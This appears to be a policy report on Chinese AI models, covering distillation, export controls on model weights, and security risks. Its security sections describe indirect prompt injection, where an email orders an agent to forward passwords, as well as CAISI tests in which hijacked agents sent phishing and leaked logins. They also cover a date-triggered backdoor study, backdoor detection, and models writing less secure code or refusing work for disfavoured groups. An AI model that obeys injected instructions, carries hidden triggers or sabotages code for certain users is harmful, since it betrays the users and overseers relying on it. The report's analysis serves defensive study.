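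Anthropic argues that distillation hides the effect of chip export controls, because Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It has published evidence of how much data Chinese companies collected from its models, but not of how good those companies' models would have been without it. An outside researcher would need to train the same model with and without the data to measure its effect.

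### Defences and the slowdown of autumn 2026

Frontier labs look for suspicious patterns of use, check who opens accounts, close fraudulent ones and share information with each other. They also protect their models' written reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences on three benchmarks, using one Qwen model to teach another. Removing the reasoning cut the effectiveness of distillation to 46% of its normal level on a mathematics test. In the other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, effectiveness stayed between 93% and 103%. Hiding the reasoning may therefore do little to protect skills such as coding, although the two models were closely related and the simulated distillers did not try to adapt.

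In October, Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate uses. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to a million in every billion legitimate requests could fail. The three agencies went further and suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer could then get worse answers without knowing it.

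These defences may already have slowed Chinese developers. One person partly blamed them for GLM-5.5's delay, and another told Reuters in November that they had slowed development at Moonshot. If this is right, the companies relied on distillation enough for its loss to matter. But both people were anonymous, neither said how much delay the defences alone had caused, and a chip shortage could have caused much of it.

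Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences would mainly affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would hold back new flagships. Yet two intermediate releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4, came out in November. Their developers may have collected the data before October, so the next few intermediate releases will show more about the defences' effect, unless the companies can get equally good data from Google and Meta.

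Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that defences against distillation could leave Chinese models about nine months behind American ones, up from three to six months. It doesn't explain where this estimate comes from, so the estimate is better treated as a guess.

### Legal claims and possible penalties

A frontier lab can most easily argue that a distiller broke the lab's terms of service, which forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. But a Chinese company that buys access through a reseller may never have accepted those terms itself, and an American court judgment would be hard to enforce in China.

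Copyright is a weaker basis for a claim. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, so text that Claude writes on its own probably has no copyright owner. A copyright claim would also be awkward for the frontier labs, because they are defending themselves against authors and news organisations that object to the use of their work for training.

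Trade secret law might cover some cases. Toner says that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The federal statute includes misrepresentation among improper means but excludes reverse engineering. A lab could argue that the false accounts were misrepresentation, while a Chinese company could reply that it only reverse engineered a product on sale. The lab could also more easily claim secrecy for a model's hidden reasoning than for answers that any customer can read.

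No American or Chinese law clearly defines unlawful distillation. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that this is why American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing. Export controls don't currently cover unauthorised distillation either, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions, which would normally forbid Americans to do business with the sanctioned companies. Sanctions on Moonshot could end its licensing deals with American cloud companies. Another option is the Entity List, which cuts off supplies of controlled American goods. Z.ai is already on it, however, and has allegedly continued to distil Claude. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as preparation for sanctions and further export controls on models and algorithms.

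The April memo proposed milder steps, mainly sharing information with American companies and helping them coordinate their defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that these steps would worry Chinese developers. Toner recommends clearer antitrust guidance, because the labs' lawyers have advised them to limit their cooperation.

Not all American companies want tougher rules. In July, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft backed an open letter describing distillation as an essential technique and calling for targeted remedies against unlawful extraction. On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it had used distillation throughout the model's training.

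### When the student's weights are public

A company that distils Claude into a closed model can sell the resulting abilities only through its own service, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can use them for free, and Anthropic can't recall them by improving its defences. Anthropic gives the example of Z.ai, which it says drew on leading American models' cyber abilities to develop GLM-5.3.

Published weights also make further distillation easier, because anyone who runs the model can see its reasoning and the probability it assigns to each possible next token, including what an API would hide. If R1 learned from GPT, as OpenAI alleges, the smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs may have indirectly learned something from GPT too.

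The legal claims weaken with each step away from the original model. An American start-up that adapts Kimi K3 has made no agreement with Anthropic, even if Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers. Anthropic would have to show that the start-up itself did something unlawful, and downloading a public file under Moonshot's licence is unlikely to be enough.

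## Export controls on the models themselves

American export rules do not apply to published weights, and the US government has used these rules mainly against closed models. By contrast, the rules that China proposed in October 2026 would apply to the transfer of weights, including their publication, but would exempt API services.

### Published weights in American law

US export rules don't apply to "published" technology, meaning technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting a file on a website open to everyone counts as publishing it. OpenAI therefore needed no export licence to put the weights of gpt-oss on Hugging Face, although people in China could download them.

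The exemption depends on how the owner shares a model, not on what the model can do. If OpenAI had sent the same weights to one customer in Brazil and otherwise kept them secret, that would have been an export. Giving technology to a foreign engineer in California can also count as an export to the engineer's home country. But an export needs a licence only if the government controls the item, the destination or the recipient. Before 2025, BIS had no specific control on model weights.

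BIS introduced an export control on model weights in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and exempted open-weight models. A developer could have published the weights of a model above that threshold without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a customer in most countries.

The threshold was high for Chinese companies. A model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach it only after training on about 160 trillion tokens:

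10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. Chinese specialists had studied it by then. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese digest of the rule dated 19 May 2025, says it hopes to help government departments in China. Seventeen months later MOFCOM chose the same threshold as the rule. It may not have copied the rule, since a 2023 executive order by President Biden and California's SB 53 used the same number, as ChinaTalk (2026) points out.

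### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen (深圳市商务发展促进中心), described the measure as a ban on foreign use of the two models. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model, closing in on US* gives security concerns as the reason.

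The order against foreign use went further than the 2025 rule, which controlled only weights, because Anthropic's foreign customers never received the weights of Fable or Mythos. The order is also hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls.

BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. It stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China this way in April 2025. A letter takes effect quickly, but other companies may not know its terms or whether they will be next. If an order also covers foreign nationals inside the United States, a company cannot comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. That may be why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether.

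Companies have limited ways to challenge such an order in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under the act or violated the Constitution. Two questions would be central:

- Is answering a request an export? The government could argue that a very capable model gives its users controlled technology in its answers. A company could reply that this justifies controlling particular answers, such as instructions for a weapon, but not the whole service.
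- Is a model protected speech? In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that encryption source code was, but the court later withdrew the decision. The argument is weaker for weights, because people can't read them as they read source code.

The government dropped the order after 19 days, according to a later bulletin from the Shenzhen centre (深圳市商务发展促进中心). Courts are often reluctant to rule on measures that are no longer in force. Lawfare argues that this episode and the government's requests for early access to new models amount to a licensing system in practice.

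The order could work only because Anthropic had never published the weights, which no government could have recalled.

### From the July talks to Announcement 48

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the app. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added several battery technologies.

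In July 2026, MOFCOM consulted large AI and chip companies about stricter controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the resulting Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

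The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the bans and licence requirements are still only proposals. The duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. However, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), written by the law firm Akin on 20 November, said that both the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled.

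### Three thresholds

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it by 20 October | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None known; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Outsiders can only estimate the figure |
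| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 | A developer can choose a slightly smaller size |
| Among the global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no official ranking |

ChinaTalk takes the figures in the first two rows from Epoch AI. The parameter threshold matters most in practice, because mixture-of-experts models need little training compute for their size. If the earlier estimate is right, K3 used roughly a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP in training, but its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the parameter threshold.

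More models will pass 2 trillion parameters soon. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A company could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion, at least until its model reaches a top ten.

The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The ranking may concern overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of user requests. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 has only 552 billion parameters, but it was the most-used model on OpenRouter in November. If officials accept OpenRouter's ranking, the draft would cover the model because it is popular, even though much stronger models exist. A model's status under the rule could also change from one day to the next, because its rank depends partly on competitors' releases and prices.

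### Models trained on sensitive data

Other entries depend on the training data. The draft would ban exports of models that provide services after being trained on China's "core data". Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* describes this as data whose leak could cause particularly serious harm to political security, the economy or public order. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence.

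There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can legally obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, including that the model doesn't reproduce that data. Suppose a company trains a medical model on a trillion tokens, of which 500 million come from records that regulators class as important. That is 0.05%, so the company could qualify. But if the model had 3 trillion parameters, the company would still need a licence because of the model's size.

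These entries apply to the weights even if the data never leaves China. They will be difficult to enforce because nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's training data from its weights. The ministries would have to rely largely on the company's own records.

### Four ways to take one model abroad

MOFCOM answered questions about the draft on the day it came out, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted the answers. They make the main test whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal apply the test to four ways of selling the same model:

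- The company runs the model in China and foreign customers use it through an API, an app or a website. This is outside the controls, because the customers receive only answers.
- A foreign customer receives the weights and runs the model on its own servers. This is an export and needs a licence, even if the Chinese company keeps all the intellectual property.
- The company runs the model in its own data centre abroad. This is also an export, because the weights have left China, but the company could get an automatic licence.
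- A phone or laptop sold abroad contains a lightweight version. This is outside the controls, although MOFCOM hasn't defined how light a version must be.

MOFCOM exempted API access to restricted models but did not extend the exemption to banned ones, so a company whose model was trained on core data may not be allowed to serve foreigners through an API.

It is unclear how the draft would apply to Moonshot's use of rented chips abroad. If Moonshot trains a model in Malaysia, the finished weights never move from China to Malaysia, but the training code does, and probably earlier versions of the model do too. The automatic licence would be available for joint research that uses foreign resources, but renting a data centre isn't obviously joint research.

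China's Export Control Law might be clearer on this point. It mainly covers military and dual-use goods, and Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* explains that it also applies when a Chinese company supplies a controlled item to a foreigner. Announcement 48 is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the rules on importing and exporting technology, not on the Export Control Law.

### What an automatic licence would mean

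The new controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The exemption would cover Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, but it can't by itself cover the first release of a new model. MOFCOM has promised an automatic export licence for first releases, which it says would let companies "report and export". According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, exports could go ahead once the company had registered.

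Officials examine each application for an ordinary licence and may refuse it. An automatic licence is supposed to let the government track exports without deciding on each one. Once published, the weights would be in the public domain and the controls would no longer apply to them. Training code the company had kept private would still need a licence.

There is no procedure yet for issuing automatic licences for technology. The closest precedent is the system for imported goods, where Colville reports that a licence usually takes ten working days. A similar wait would hardly matter for a flagship model that took months to train, but it would be awkward for a developer who releases small improvements every few days.

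Colville expects the ministries to monitor open-source releases more than obstruct them, but says they could later use the system to delay or block a release. In 2025, MOFCOM disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing ordinary licences slowly, though it has not used automatic licences this way. The promise covers only restricted technology, so a company could not rely on it to publish a banned model or a tool for generating malicious code.

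The draft rule might cover software as well as models, including tools like DeepInfer, which DeepSeek published for running its models faster. The draft lists methods for running a model faster among its core technologies, and DeepInfer supports V4.1-Flash. If V4.1-Flash counts as one of the world's top ten models, DeepSeek may need a licence to publish a similar tool in future.

The draft also gives companies a reason to publish models before the final rule takes effect, because they will never need a licence for weights that are already public.

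### The same cases under both systems

The next table compares current American law with the Chinese draft for a model that is above one of the Chinese thresholds and was not trained on core or important data.

| Case | United States | China, if the draft becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer posts the weights online | No licence | Automatic licence for the first release |
| Foreign customer uses the API | Normally no licence, but the June order stopped foreign use of two models | No licence |
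| Developer sends closed weights to a foreign customer | No general requirement since the 2025 rule ended | Ordinary licence |
| Foreign company adapts published weights | No licence | No licence |
| Start-up moves to Singapore and a foreign company buys it | No general requirement for its models | Licence if Chinese technology on the list changes hands |

Derivatives made abroad are the simplest case. Deep Cogito adapted DeepSeek-V3 in the United States from weights that were already public, so nothing new left China. But a start-up in Hangzhou that improved K3 and sold the new weights privately to a customer in Dubai would be exporting something that isn't public. It would probably need an ordinary licence, even though anyone can download the original K3.

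The Singapore case is based on Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese government used its investment review powers to have the sale reversed. Companies must now register when a foreign owner takes control of listed technology from China, and ChinaTalk expects that similar deals will need an export licence.

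This would not apply to everything a company founded by Chinese engineers makes. If Manus had written its software in Singapore after moving, a buyer could argue that the sale transferred no Chinese technology. Most companies that move take some code with them, so the buyer and seller would have to work out which code came from China. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists changes of control and minority investments among the issues the announcement leaves open.

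### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the registration duty

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first major test of the registration duty. Moonshot introduced it a week after Announcement 48 and published the full weights on 4 November, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is on the draft list. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the release as making the model available for independent deployment, which an API service does not allow.

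It isn't publicly known whether Moonshot registered, or even whether it had to. Inc. Russia wrote at the model's launch that nobody knew whether the new system would apply to its weights. A company must register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- permits its use abroad;
- lets a foreign entity take ownership or control of the technology;
- exports in some other way that MOFCOM specifies.

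The second case seems to fit best. Moonshot's copyright licence lets foreigners use the weights, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list permission to use model weights as an example of this case. The registration form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

But the form suits a sale better than a download. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the exporter must state the technology's recipient, destination country and value. Anyone in any country can download weights from Hugging Face for free, so the exporter would have no specific recipient or destination to name and would have to put the value at zero.

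Moonshot could also argue that much of K3.1 Pro was already public, since it built the model on K3. But it had changed part of the architecture and trained the model much further, and the new weights had never been public.

Registration caused no obvious delay. Before it applied, Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after it began selling access to the model. For K3.1 Pro, released under registration, the interval was eleven or twelve days, depending on whether the launch is dated 23 or 24 October. Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on 20 November, also under registration. Registration has therefore not stopped major Chinese releases, but this is weak evidence of how the ministries would handle licences that they can refuse.

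Sharing a model before its release may be harder than publishing it. Huawei's engineers analysed K3.1 Pro in advance so that it would run on Huawei's chips from the first day, but that transfer took place within China. If Moonshot gave an American cloud company the weights early for the same purpose, it would be sending unpublished technology to a known foreign recipient. Moonshot would clearly have to register, and under the draft it might need an ordinary licence.

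### Is it pointless to control American models?

The June order also revived an older argument about export controls. Moonshot announced K3 about two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, and claimed that it came close to Fable. If foreigners can download such a model for free, the argument goes, the United States gains nothing by keeping Fable from them:

1. The United States restricts a closed model to deny its capabilities to foreign rivals or criminals.
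2. Chinese open-weight models offer comparable capabilities.
3. Anyone denied the American model can use a Chinese one instead.
4. The restriction therefore denies nobody anything important, and only costs American companies customers.

Under the long-standing US export-law concept of "foreign availability", a control may be ineffective if other countries can supply a product of comparable quality in sufficient quantity. Open-weight models are easy to supply in quantity because anyone can copy the files, although running a model as large as K3 takes expensive hardware. Whether foreign availability would undermine controls on US models therefore depends mainly on the quality of the Chinese alternatives.

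#### Which uses

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows some of the results from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, and the other scores are out of 100.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three American models |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (office documents) | 64.4 | 62.2 (Opus 5.5) |
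| GDPval-AA v2.1 (professional work) | 1,846 | 1,866 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at the command line) | 65.7 | 66.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 39.4 | 65.8 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 74.7 | 100 (GPT-6 Astra) |
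| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws) | 20.7 | 42.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

For office work and some coding, K3.1 Pro is a realistic substitute. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1. The chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, said the company halved its AI spending after moving to Kimi and GLM, Inc. Russia reports. Because foreign users could switch to such models, a ban on their using Claude for spreadsheets would achieve very little.

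The gaps are much larger in hard science and cybersecurity, which are more likely to worry a government. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had deliberately made weaker at finding vulnerabilities. These results also come from a developer testing its own model, so they probably don't understate that model's abilities. In Agent Arena, which evaluates models in real users' work sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall.

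The argument is therefore strongest for the uses that governments have least reason to restrict. But even a weaker open model can be dangerous, and its users don't have to get past an API operator's filters. The value of restricting an American model depends on how much more harm it could do than the free model already allows.

#### For how long

A restriction on a new model can at most deny its capabilities until an open model catches up:

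time gained = capability lag − time the American model has already been on sale.

If Chinese models are six months behind and the government restricts a model two months after its release, the restriction gains four months. Epoch AI's scores put Chinese models 4.4 to 8.5 months behind in 2026, so a restriction from the first day would have gained about that long. This might be enough time to repair software flaws that the model can find, but the restriction would not keep a capability from China permanently.

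Fable 5 had no equal substitute during the June order. GLM-5.2, the best Chinese open model at the time, was 10.5 points behind it on Epoch AI's index, or about nine months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. K3 reduced the gap to about 5 points, but it came out after the order had ended. K3 is therefore better evidence that long restrictions lose their effect than that this one had no effect.

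Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often exaggerate how close China is, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

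#### Access and supply

The restriction may also affect whether the second premise holds. If Chinese companies improve their models by distilling Claude, cutting off their access could slow the next Chinese model and lengthen the lag. But an order that bans honest foreign customers would be a clumsy way to do this, since the alleged distillers already used false accounts and resellers.

The harm to American companies is more certain. While the order was in effect, a German company that used Fable lost access because of a decision in Washington. Repeated orders like this would give foreign customers a good reason to choose open-weight models, wherever the developer is based.

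The argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. Announcement 48 makes that less certain, because MOFCOM could refuse a release or take months over a supposedly automatic licence. If it did either, K3.1 Pro would become a poorer substitute as frontier models improved, and American controls would stay effective for longer.

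## Security risks and military use

A company that runs a Chinese model may worry about its own data and software. Other people may worry that criminals will use the same free model against them, and the US government worries about what the Chinese military gains. These risks need different remedies, though debates about security often treat them as one problem. For example, running the model on its own servers makes the company's data safer, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing the model or the Chinese military from benefiting from it.

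### Where the data goes

The Chinese authorities could demand the prompts and documents that people send to DeepSeek's app. The data may also leak. VentureBeat reports that the security company Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025, and that another company, NowSecure, found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These are weaknesses of the service, not the weights, since a privately hosted model returns no data to its developer, as AISI points out.

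### Hijacked agents

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, websites and files that an AI agent reads while it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains an order to forward all saved passwords. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI also calls this indirect prompt injection.

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

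Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open models, but fewer than the closed American ones. DeepSeek's result therefore doesn't apply to all Chinese open models. The closed American models ran with extra safeguards from their developers, which a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 lacks, so openness may explain part of the gap.

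### Political slant

In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and the slant appeared in both English and Chinese, according to iHLS.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November with a larger set of questions, and the results varied widely by language. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company using the model in Spanish might never notice the slant, while a Chinese-language news service in Singapore would encounter it often. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 doesn't include a political test, so it doesn't show whether newer models are less slanted.

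Further training can remove some of the slant. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of them, but CTGT's model said there was (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over.

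### Insecure code

A political slant may also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and changed only a phrase about who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 121 versions of this phrase, each sent five times with every task, for 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model graded the code for security. CrowdStrike checked 85 of the grades by hand and found that the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

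When prompts contained no politically sensitive phrases, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe flaws. That is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, which headlines reported as an increase of up to 50%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1 planned the full program in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer.

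CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. Training that gave the model negative associations with certain groups may have made its work for them worse as a side effect. The same bias was often stronger in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. CTGT's finding that censorship did not carry over through distillation may therefore not apply to every model or kind of bias.

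Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, ran a similar test in 2026 on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Its report *What's in America's Code?* says that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for the US government. The increases for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 were much smaller, with one at 5% and the other at 20%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 showed no change and that its code had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

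This evidence is weaker than CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 programs across five models and 27 phrases, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of model and phrase, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Booz Allen also says the Chinese models refused every China-related task in a set of sensitive government projects and accepted the same tasks about Russia. But no model in its chart has an average refusal rate above 80% on the China-related tasks. The models may treat the two countries differently, but the difference can't be as absolute as Booz Allen says.

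Buyers should test the model they plan to use with the instructions it will receive at work. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both warn that ordinary benchmarks or a single trial can miss these effects. The finished code needs a security review whichever model wrote it, since even the best models write flawed programs.

### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only under a chosen condition. *SilentCall* (2026) planted one in open-weight agents, in which the date triggered a hidden tool call. Standard benchmarks missed it because they measure ordinary use. The study tested only one trigger and one type of harmful action, in two sizes of the same model family, so larger models may behave differently.

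*SilentCall* warns that whoever converts a popular model to another file format could add a backdoor, just as the original developer could. Someone who downloads a Qwen model converted by a third party therefore has to trust both Alibaba and the third party.

Researchers can examine published weights for signs of tampering, which they can't do with a closed service. *AI Integrity* (2026) says that tests are inadequate if they only send questions to a model, but that inspecting its internal workings can often reveal backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) explains that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so researchers can often extract the trigger and the intended response. The trigger also produces recognisable signals inside the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research intended to lead to a practical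 scanner.

Another method compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of a trusted one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sorted test prompts into 518 groups and looked for unusually large differences. In a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had tampered with, requests for help with threats stood out by about six standard deviations. But the method needs a suitable trusted model, which may not exist for a new flagship Chinese model.

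Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese open model. The security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoors, according to Datasaur, a company that encourages businesses to use such models. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code it tested, and Albergotti writes that there has never been solid evidence to support the fear of backdoors. But Chinese developers rarely publish their training data, and Willison argues that nobody can conclusively rule out a backdoor without it.

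A spy would also have reasons to prefer a hosted service to published weights. The service's operator can give one customer altered answers for a day and leave no evidence with the customer. A backdoor in published weights stays in every copy, so researchers can find it years later and ruin the developer's reputation.

### What self-hosting changes

The table compares use of the Chinese developer's own service with a copy on the user's servers.

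| Risk | Developer's service | User's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can read prompts and files | Yes | No |
| Developer's systems leak the data | Yes | No, but the user's own systems may leak |
| Developer changes the model without notice | Yes | No |
| Political slant and refusals | Yes, possibly with extra filters | Remains, though further training may reduce it |
| Less secure code | Yes | Remains |
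| Hijacking of agents | Yes | Remains, but the user can limit what the agent may do |
| Backdoor planted in training | Possible | Possible, but easier to inspect and contain |

The risk in the last row depends on what the model can access. If a law firm uses Qwen offline to summarise documents, a backdoor could distort the summaries but couldn't send the documents to anyone. A coding agent with internet access and the company's passwords could do much more damage, even if it runs on the company's own machines.

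### Misuse of published models

An open model can also harm people who never use it, because criminals can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. The same is true of American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

#### Terrorism

A test by Tech Against Terrorism suggests that neither a model's country of origin nor its openness is a good guide to how easily terrorists can get help from it while its safeguards are intact. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, describes the test in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US military academy at West Point. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open, from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide.

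Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest models tested, with China's MiniMax close behind. Across all models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Openness mattered much more once someone had removed the safeguards. Two open models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

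Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many involved open models. Such records probably undercount open-model cases, because labs can find misuse of closed models in their own logs, but nobody keeps central logs for downloaded models.

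#### Cyberattacks

Safeguards in leading Chinese models have done little to block offensive cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in CAISI's test, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build attacks from known software flaws. Such tasks aren't obviously criminal, because security engineers do the same work to test their own systems. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks either, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

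K3 succeeded once in the simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms. The result doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack a real company, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

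Low cost could partly make up for weaker ability. In AISI's earlier tests, one attempt at this attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. But V4 Pro completed less of the attack on average, and extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

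According to AISI, the lag of open models behind closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the same lag would put a similar open model between August and November. AISI cautions that the past lag may not predict how soon open models will match such a large jump.

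#### Biological weapons

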